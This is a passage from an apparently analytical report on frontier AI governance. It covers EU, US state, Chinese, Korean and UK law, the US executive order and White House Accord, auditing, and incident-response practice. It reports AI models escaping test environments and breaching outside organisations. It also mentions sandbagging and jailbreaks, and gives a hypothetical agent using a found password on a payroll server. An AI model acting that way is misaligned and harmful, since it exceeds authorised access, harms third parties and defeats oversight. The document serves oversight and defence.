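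The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework much like the company policies described earlier. The framework must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation and cyber offence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out cyber ability, but a signatory's framework can't. For each risk, the signatory defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and decides beforehand which are acceptable. It must normally bring in outside evaluators, and by the time of release it must send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision. But the company chooses the tiers, and it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report.

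Signatories must also protect their models' weights from theft by outsiders and disloyal staff. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little. If open-weight models match today's best closed models in 2027, as the NCSC expects, the Code could stop requiring companies to protect many models they now guard closely.

### What has the AI Office enforced?

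For the first year, the AI Office had to rely on developers' cooperation. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Gao notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) that the office can also order a company to take a model off the market.

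The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

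Its first big test concerns the summer's breaches, in which OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face and Anthropic's got into three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and might open formal proceedings that month or in January.

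So four months of enforcement have produced questions but no formal case against either company. Some of this delay is needed for fairness. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes procedures that let a company see the file and answer preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. Staffing is a bigger worry. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model, and a team of 36 could hardly examine several such models a year as thoroughly as their developers do.

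### Does the AI Act cover tests that go wrong?

The Commission could also lose on a point of law. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Lawyers quoted in the press think the Act therefore doesn't apply to the summer's breaches, because those happened during tests.

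Stanciuc's report gives the opposing view that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 lends this some support because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also wouldn't protect a company that was testing a model it already sold. A weaker argument is that the Act withholds the exemption from "testing in real-world conditions". The Act defines this as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, which poorly describes an agent that escapes a simulation by accident.

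The argument from Article 55 seems the best of these, though a court could decide that a general exemption overrides it. If it did, the Act would leave a developer largely unsupervised while it has a powerful new model that nobody else has seen. It is also uncertain how agents will be regulated, since the European Commission calls its own thinking on this "only preliminary".

### California and New York

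California's law explicitly addresses unreleased models. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than ten times the computation in the EU's threshold, so it would not cover the 520-billion-parameter model. Its main duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

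These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, how they use outside testers, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they manage the dangers of using a model internally. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They may withhold trade secrets and details that would weaken their security if disclosed.

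The company still chooses the thresholds, the tests and the acceptable level of risk, and no official has to approve a release. But a company that breaks its own published framework breaks the law, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This usefully strengthens the policies described earlier, which companies could otherwise ignore or change overnight. Companies can still change them, but must publish any major change and the reasons within 30 days. The law may encourage vague promises, though, because these are harder to break, and $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with these duties.

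SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's own framework, so the law makes companies plan for much smaller disasters. The definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but oddly, it doesn't clearly cover one in which a criminal directs the model at every step.

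New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue. New York goes further by creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and make rules. It also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

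Federal law could override both statutes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Developers therefore have to comply with the two statutes unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

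### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China intervenes before a service reaches the public. Its Interim Measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023. As Irigoyen and colleagues explain, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security evaluation and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials review these submissions before launch, so filing is much like applying for a licence.

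A national standard in effect since November 2025 describes what providers should test. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it in their reviews. It grew out of a February 2024 technical document that called for at least 2,000 test questions, acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled, and refusals of no more than 5% of harmless questions. These requirements are far more specific than Article 15, but "security" in them largely means control over content, including political content, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into networks.

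The Interim Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover internal systems or what people abroad do with downloaded weights, so Moonshot could have complied fully and still published a model that refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to such risks. The second version, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of open-weight models, but it is guidance, not law. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding and mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to monitoring AI risks and supporting AI research, but gives AI companies few specific duties. Its higher fines probably matter more. A company now faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if a security failure has especially serious consequences, such as disabling the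 main functions of critical infrastructure.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models, defined by the same computing threshold as in California, to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

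The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend security duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, with fines of up to £17 million or 4% of turnover. Small organisations that get AI security tools through these companies would benefit.

### Which kind of trigger adapts best?

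These laws use three kinds of trigger, and they differ in how easily officials can change them when the technology changes.

| Trigger | Examples | What it can miss | Who can change it without a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Article 15 of the AI Act | A very capable model in an ordinary job, such as answering email | The Commission, but only within the areas already listed |
| Computing power or capability | Article 55 of the AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act, South Korea's Act | A dangerous model that took little computation to train | The Commission in the EU and the government in South Korea, but nobody in California |
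| Filing or approval | China's Interim Measures | Internal systems, and weights that people use abroad | Regulators, by changing what they test |

Use is the worst trigger for rules about hacking ability. If the wholesaler's supplier replaced its model with one ten times better at breaking into computers, the assistant would still not be high-risk, because its use would be the same. Use works better as a trigger for harm that depends on the setting, such as a bad decision about a patient. Canada has a more refined version for its federal departments, which must answer 51 questions about the risks of any project that automates decisions about people. Irigoyen and colleagues report that the answers place each project on one of four levels, and that the highest level requires outside review.

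Chinese regulators can adapt most easily, because they can revise the tests themselves and block a service before anyone uses it. But they can also block it for reasons unrelated to security, and applicants have little power to object. A democracy could base approval only on published security criteria and give applicants a right of appeal, but it would first have to write those criteria.

Computing power is a crude measure, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas establishing capability takes months of testing. The EU's rule is the most flexible. The Commission can change the threshold, add other indicators or designate a single model, and the European Parliament and the member states have three months to block a new threshold. In California, a state agency only recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature has to pass them.

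Any fixed threshold for computing power becomes outdated as training gets more efficient, and it doesn't reflect what a model can gain after training from a larger token budget. Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to decide who has to run tests, but the safeguards a model needs should depend on the results. The EU's Code of Practice nearly does this, but it lets companies decide which results count. The AI Office could fix that without going back to the legislature by publishing minimum tiers for cyber offence when it next revises the Code.

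### Cost, fragmentation and delay

The usual complaint that these laws cost too much, especially for small companies, is unconvincing for the computing thresholds. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost seven million hours to reach the EU's threshold. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, and a company that can afford that can also afford testing. The complaint is stronger for Article 15, which can apply to a ten-person firm that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model. Legislators have partly accepted this, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they extended the Act's support for small firms to some larger ones.

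Another complaint is that the laws are fragmented. A developer that sells worldwide faces computing thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, different definitions of disaster and a Chinese review of its content. But much of the paperwork overlaps, and because New York followed California, one framework can largely satisfy both states. A federal statute could do the same for the whole country if it set duties of its own. A statute that only cancelled the state laws would also treat companies consistently, but by leaving them with no duties.

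A single statute doesn't guarantee consistent enforcement either. National authorities will enforce most of the EU's high-risk rules, and Gao reports that only eight of the 27 member states had named a contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

Delay is the hardest problem to answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that engineers often respond to security threats with technical fixes, while responses to broader harms have to wait for platform policies, cooperation between institutions and legislation. The Omnibus delayed Article 15 by 16 months for uses such as hiring. If cyber time horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, they will grow about tenfold in that time. The Commission defends the delay by saying that the technical standards weren't ready, and companies can't easily prove compliance without them.

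That defence doesn't cover the duty to answer a regulator's questions, which a company can do without a technical standard. The EU could have enforced that duty from the start. Instead, it made developers of general-purpose models comply a year before it could penalise them. This gave developers time to write their frameworks but left the AI Office without compulsory powers when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

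## How does the US federal government oversee the most capable models?

No US federal statute sets out what a company must do before releasing a frontier model. Federal oversight relies on an executive order that asks developers for early access, export-control powers, and a two-page accord that six companies signed in September 2026. The order and the accord are officially voluntary, but in June the government made one developer withdraw two models and pressed another to narrow a release.

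Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily offered their models for government testing before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does the testing, and other leading developers have since joined. The institute favours building on this arrangement because a company could show CAISI a markedly more capable model a few weeks before release without any new law. But the government could not require testing if a company declined.

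### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

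The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this work. They consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. (The order also created the vulnerability clearinghouse described earlier.)

An earlier draft of the executive order asked for 90 days of access. The White House dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. Some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Their impatience is understandable, since the best closed models are only four to seven months ahead of open-weight ones. A 90-day wait would use up 43% to 75% of that lead, and a 30-day wait would use up 14% to 25%.

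Under the order, the 30 days of access come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, although Defense One describes them as access before public release. Hospitals and software companies that want to repair their systems may therefore have to wait too, so the order could shorten defenders' head start by up to a month even though it is meant to strengthen cyber defence.

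A month is long enough to run existing tests, but AISI's hardest network took five months to build, so the NSA has to design the tests before a new model arrives.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to it. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats similar models from different companies alike. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to explain their decisions.

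Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Agencies therefore can't base such a requirement on that part of the order, but their powers under other laws are unchanged, so the provision is weaker than the ban on licensing that Defense One reported. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argues that the president couldn't have created a licensing system without a statute anyway. Ten days later, the Commerce Department turned to export-control law.

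### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using the model. Americans lost access too, probably because a company can't easily verify every user's nationality. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

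Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government apparently acted because of a jailbreak that Amazon had brought to its attention. The decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this is a strained fit for a chatbot because a foreign user has at most potential access to answers the model hasn't yet written, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access isn't a release. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

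Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July. This staged access was a much milder intervention than the one against Anthropic, since nobody lost a product they were already using.

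Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* gives the government's "voluntary" system too much credit in saying that officials used it to shape the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks. The benchmark and the framework weren't due until 1 August, so officials were acting before they had to have a threshold, a procedure or a time limit in place.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government was still withholding the details.

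### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Lawfare reached a similar view in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. No law requires developers to get government approval before selling an AI model, as a licensing system would, but a developer that watched Anthropic lose two products for 19 days has good reason to treat government requests as mandatory.

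The administration says it works with companies rather than licensing them. The order commits the government to collaboration with the private sector and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise describes the order as a measure to speed up security work, "not a comprehensive AI regulatory regime". That seems to be an accurate description of the text, but the law firm published its analysis on 4 June, eight days before the government acted against Anthropic.

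I would put it slightly differently from either side.

The government has shown that it has the power of a licensing authority, but it hasn't accepted the obligations. A company that applies for a licence normally knows the criteria, gets a decision by a certain date and can appeal. The June order expressly creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't even hold the government to the 30 days. Transformer calls the result "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted arbitrarily and after the model had gone on sale.

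Just Security expects courts to block any permit scheme that lacks a basis in statute, but that protects developers only if one of them sues. Anthropic got its models back in less time than most lawsuits take, and a company that will need the government's cooperation on its next release may prefer to negotiate.

The James Madison Institute warns that any federal choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Transformer raised the same concern about the current administration. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials feared the model or disliked the company.

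Publishing the procedure would answer much of this criticism. The NSA could keep its test questions secret and still announce who decides, what kind of evidence counts, how long a decision takes and where a developer can appeal. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous ability. The order rejects a mandatory system, but its benchmark may already provide the hardest part of one.

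### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, for which later White House statements list SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

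- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
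- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This design is familiar from banking and accounting, and it addresses a weakness in the companies' own policies by letting evaluators report worrying results to someone other than the executives who want to release the model. But the committee is still part of the company. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The accord also doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon, which didn't sign, or foreign developers such as Moonshot.

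The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

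There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having examined a model. Oddly, companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Auditors hired early can point out gaps in a draft, but any who help write the standards will later have to judge their own work.

Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA's involvement when Trump announced the force in October, although the June order had given the agency a leading role. CISA works more closely than any other federal agency with the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems.

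### What would make an external audit worth having?

An auditor compares what a company does with criteria. In a financial audit, the criteria come from accounting standards that the company didn't write. Under the accord, each company sets its own minimum standards, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company fully complies with weak standards. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have the same limitation.

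The company also chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. This is normal in accounting, but it gives auditors a reason to avoid upsetting their clients. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI auditing has no such board. Companies could pay into a common fund that a public body would use to hire and assign auditors, so that no developer could choose a lenient one.

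Auditors' access matters at least as much. OpenAI's own testers, who could see the internal rules of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, found jailbreaks that outside firms had missed. An auditor with only a customer's access might well have approved those safeguards. An auditor can also hardly investigate sandbagging from test scores alone. Neither the accord nor the December commitments specify what auditors may see.

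The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish them. Some secrecy is sensible, because attackers could use a full report to get past the safeguards. But a hospital choosing a supplier needs to know at least who did the audit, which models and safeguards it covered, what it left out and whether the auditor found serious problems. A summary could include all of this without helping attackers.

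Two audit executives argued in November that auditors need rules too. One of them, Avani Desai, is chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system.

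Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, use open methods, disclose their commercial relationships and have their work independently reviewed. Few firms now have all the skills needed. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Desai thinks neither background alone is enough to assess every part of an AI system.

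The other executive, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both executives have a commercial interest, because strict qualifications would keep out cheaper competitors and could raise the price of an audit. Their argument is still sound, because a developer that can choose any auditor and any scope will be tempted to choose an easy audit, and its rivals will then have less reason to pay for a rigorous one.

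Even a rigorous audit goes out of date when the developer releases a new model. Desai welcomes a new service that combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. That is frequent by accounting standards, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, less than a quarter apart. Auditors should probably examine frontier developers at each model release rather than on a fixed schedule.

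### A hazard scale and resident examiners

Several of the companies and their critics want Congress to go further than the accord. In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including independent assessment and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Six days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other civil-society groups wrote to Senate leaders calling for mandatory, independent audits against government standards. They also asked Congress to leave states free to adopt stricter laws.

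Anthropic has drafted its own bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The bill would give the department a clearer legal basis than the one it used against Anthropic in June.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a more detailed alternative, appeared in November. It is a short policy outline, not a bill, and names no sponsor. It would treat AI like nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, with protections that get stronger as the danger increases.

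NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common hazard scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during a model's development. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions.

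The plan settles several questions that the accord leaves open:

| Question | White House Accord | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | Each company, with shared standards to follow | Federal agencies |
| Who chooses the examiner? | The company | The government |
| What access does the examiner get? | Undefined | Full access to facilities and models |
| Who sees the findings? | The company's board committee | Undefined, though the hazard scale would be public |
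| Can the examiner stop a release? | No | Undefined |

The last row shows the proposal's main weakness. Examiners would "identify and address" risks, but the outline doesn't explain what happens if a company disagrees with them. Its section on penalties covers only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Companies doing that work could face civil liability if they knowingly conceal serious risks, but a developer that ignored the examiners' warnings about a civilian model might face no penalty.

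The comparison with nuclear material also has limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and its properties don't depend on the tools used with it, but a model's measured ability depends on how testers run it. A larger token budget alone could move the same model up a level. The agencies would need to specify the test conditions along with the levels. They would also need to keep revising both, because at a doubling time of 4.7 months, cyber time horizons would grow about 2.4-fold in the six months it took to write the scale.

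Resident examiners are a better idea, since they would see problems before release and wouldn't depend on the company for their fees. But federal examiners worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and didn't prevent it. Examiners who spend years at one company can come to share its view of the risks, so the government would have to rotate them between companies.

The government would also have to find people who understand both frontier models and network security, and developers can pay them far more. The June order directed officials to expand hiring through the US Tech Force, a programme launched in December 2025 to recruit technical staff. Defense One reported that the programme had hired ten people by late May.

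## What must happen after an AI system causes or suffers a breach?

No test or examiner will catch every failure, so people also need to agree in advance on what to do after one. Incident response can be proactive, since it prevents harm if each report leads someone to change a control before the same failure happens again. The company in the earlier example did this by adding stray passwords to its cyber range after it learned that its agent had tried one.

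The first edition of NIST's incident guide, in 2004, helped organisations set up a response team. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), makes response part of an organisation's whole security strategy, as Nelson (2026) explained in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* at a NIST workshop in May. In *AI Incident Management*, presented at the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted the US AI Action Plan, which calls for planning now so that a failed AI system does as little damage as possible to critical services.

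NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that the workshop's 400-plus attendees discussed gaps in preparedness. It lists the division of responsibility among developers, deploying organisations and users as work still to do. Less than ten weeks after the workshop, OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's breaches.

### How the breaches came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in a supplier's test environment had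 connected them to the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

The UK's AISI reported a separate case on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection wasn't the cause. Later that month CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and in September The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*.

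Anthropic found its cases by searching transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AI agents searched 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, but missed one of the four breaches now known. Anthropic disclosed that breach on 9 September, 41 days after the other three. It has since searched 481 million transcripts and found no more.

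Publicity seems to have worked as a crude reporting system. Anthropic referred to OpenAI's disclosure in its own and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Meta's and Google's cases became public within the next two months. But regulators, including the EU's, had no better source of information than the public did.

OpenAI paused some training and tightened its security requirements. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the breaches and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. This access is generous, but Anthropic still chose its own investigator, which an airline can't do after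 a crash.

### Would basic precautions have been enough?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks the developers have little excuse. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) argue that long-established security practices would probably have prevented the breaches. They say the breaches also affected the website of Australia's healthcare system, and that developers discovered most of the incidents long afterwards because they hadn't monitored their tests properly.

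The argument fits Anthropic's breaches best, because an engineer can check within minutes, before a test starts, whether the test machine can reach an outside website. It fits OpenAI's breach less well, because OpenAI had taken the ordinary precaution of isolating its test environment, but models this good at finding weaknesses broke out anyway. AISI's testers wanted the model to have internet access, so they would have needed to limit which sites it could use and what it could do there.

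McKinney and Python's argument about monitoring is stronger. An alarm during the test could have shortened any of these breaches, whatever the cause, and such alarms are not new.

If the EFF is right, though, some of the world's richest technology companies knew about network isolation and monitoring and still got them wrong. Another list of good practices will help only if somebody checks whether companies follow it.

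### The ten federal practices

In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued a list of ten voluntary practices, which fall into five stages. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which developers test AI models.

The first practice is to prepare by putting technical controls in place. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, to send its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and to allow connections only to approved addresses where possible. Developers should also block channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. The most important advice is to design these controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations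 and vulnerabilities", because a laboratory that relies on its models to follow instructions to stay in place has no protection when one doesn't follow them.

Second, developers should decide beforehand how to score an incident's severity, hold drills, work with independent auditors, and set up a channel through which outsiders can report what an agent has done to them. The reporting channel takes few resources and could matter a great deal, because a victim may notice a breach months before the developer does.

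The third and fourth practices are to monitor for unexpected activity and to check that the monitoring works. Anthropic's incomplete search shows why the check is necessary. A developer could plant 100 imitation breaches among its transcripts and count how many the search finds. If it finds 75, the search probably misses about a quarter of similar breaches, so finding none is weak evidence that none occurred.

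**Respond.** Practices five and six are to collect evidence and to shut down the unwanted activity. Running a generative model again may not reproduce what it did, so investigators need the original inputs, commands, stored memory and model version. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that the developer discards after one test. Discarding them stops an agent from leaving anything behind for its next run, but it also destroys the evidence unless the logs are already stored elsewhere. Continuously copying the logs to a system the agent can't reach prevents this loss and lets staff stop the agent at once without worrying about erasing evidence.

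**Recover.** Under practice seven, the developer verifies and strengthens containment before the agent resumes work. Recovery is different when the AI system is the victim. If an attacker has poisoned an agent's memory with a false bank account number, restarting the agent does not help, because it will read the same memory again. Staff have to restore a copy of the memory from before the attack and check every invoice the agent has written since.

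The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Affected parties can then change their passwords, the government can warn other developers, and researchers can look for the same weakness elsewhere.

Although the practices are mainly for developers, the NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. Adopting all of them is too much for a clinic with an AI booking assistant, which needs an off switch, logs and someone to call, but doesn't need to worry about agents copying model weights.

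### Telling incidents apart

The agencies treat an AI system as the source of a control incident, and a computer system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. A near-miss is an event that had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but didn't become one.

Suppose the wholesaler has an agent repair its stock-keeping program overnight and limits it to a test server. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file. The night could end in several ways:

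- The agent writes in its plan that it will use the password on the payroll server, but reaches its time limit first. This is a near-miss.
- It logs in to the payroll server and copies some records. This is a control incident, and also a cybersecurity incident because the agent had no authority to see the records.
- It leaves the password alone, but tests the repaired program by placing a real order with a supplier. This is a control incident, though probably not a cybersecurity incident. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of the difference.
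- It logs in to the payroll server because an attacker had hidden an instruction to do so in the old file. This is a cybersecurity incident but not primarily a control incident, since the agencies count an attacker's instruction as an instruction.

The right repair depends on the category. For instance, the wholesaler should remove the agent's ability to buy things after the real order, but should respond to the hidden instruction by asking who was able to edit the file.

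Some cases are harder to classify. If the payroll server refuses the login, the attempt looks like a near-miss, but a strict reader could call it a control incident because the agent still broke the limit on its task. The answer depends on whether the attempt was "significant", and the agencies leave incident severity scores to future work. The NSA's press release adds to the confusion by describing control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts", although the joint definition includes actions that affect nobody outside the company. Developers would do better to use the broader definition, because they can learn from a failure inside the laboratory before one harms people outside it.

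### Why would anyone report a near-miss?

A company gains little from telling outsiders about a breach that almost happened. Disclosing it might embarrass the company, attract a regulator's attention or help a competitor, while most of the benefit goes to other companies that can avoid the same mistake.

In US aviation, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of safety problems. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers could have a similar arrangement, in which an independent body removes the company's name from a report and shares the lesson. The protection from penalties would have to exclude deliberate violations and cases where somebody was harmed, or companies could use a report to escape responsibility.

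NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets set criteria. Near-misses belong mostly in information sharing, because people are more candid with recipients who can't fine them.

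### When must a company report?

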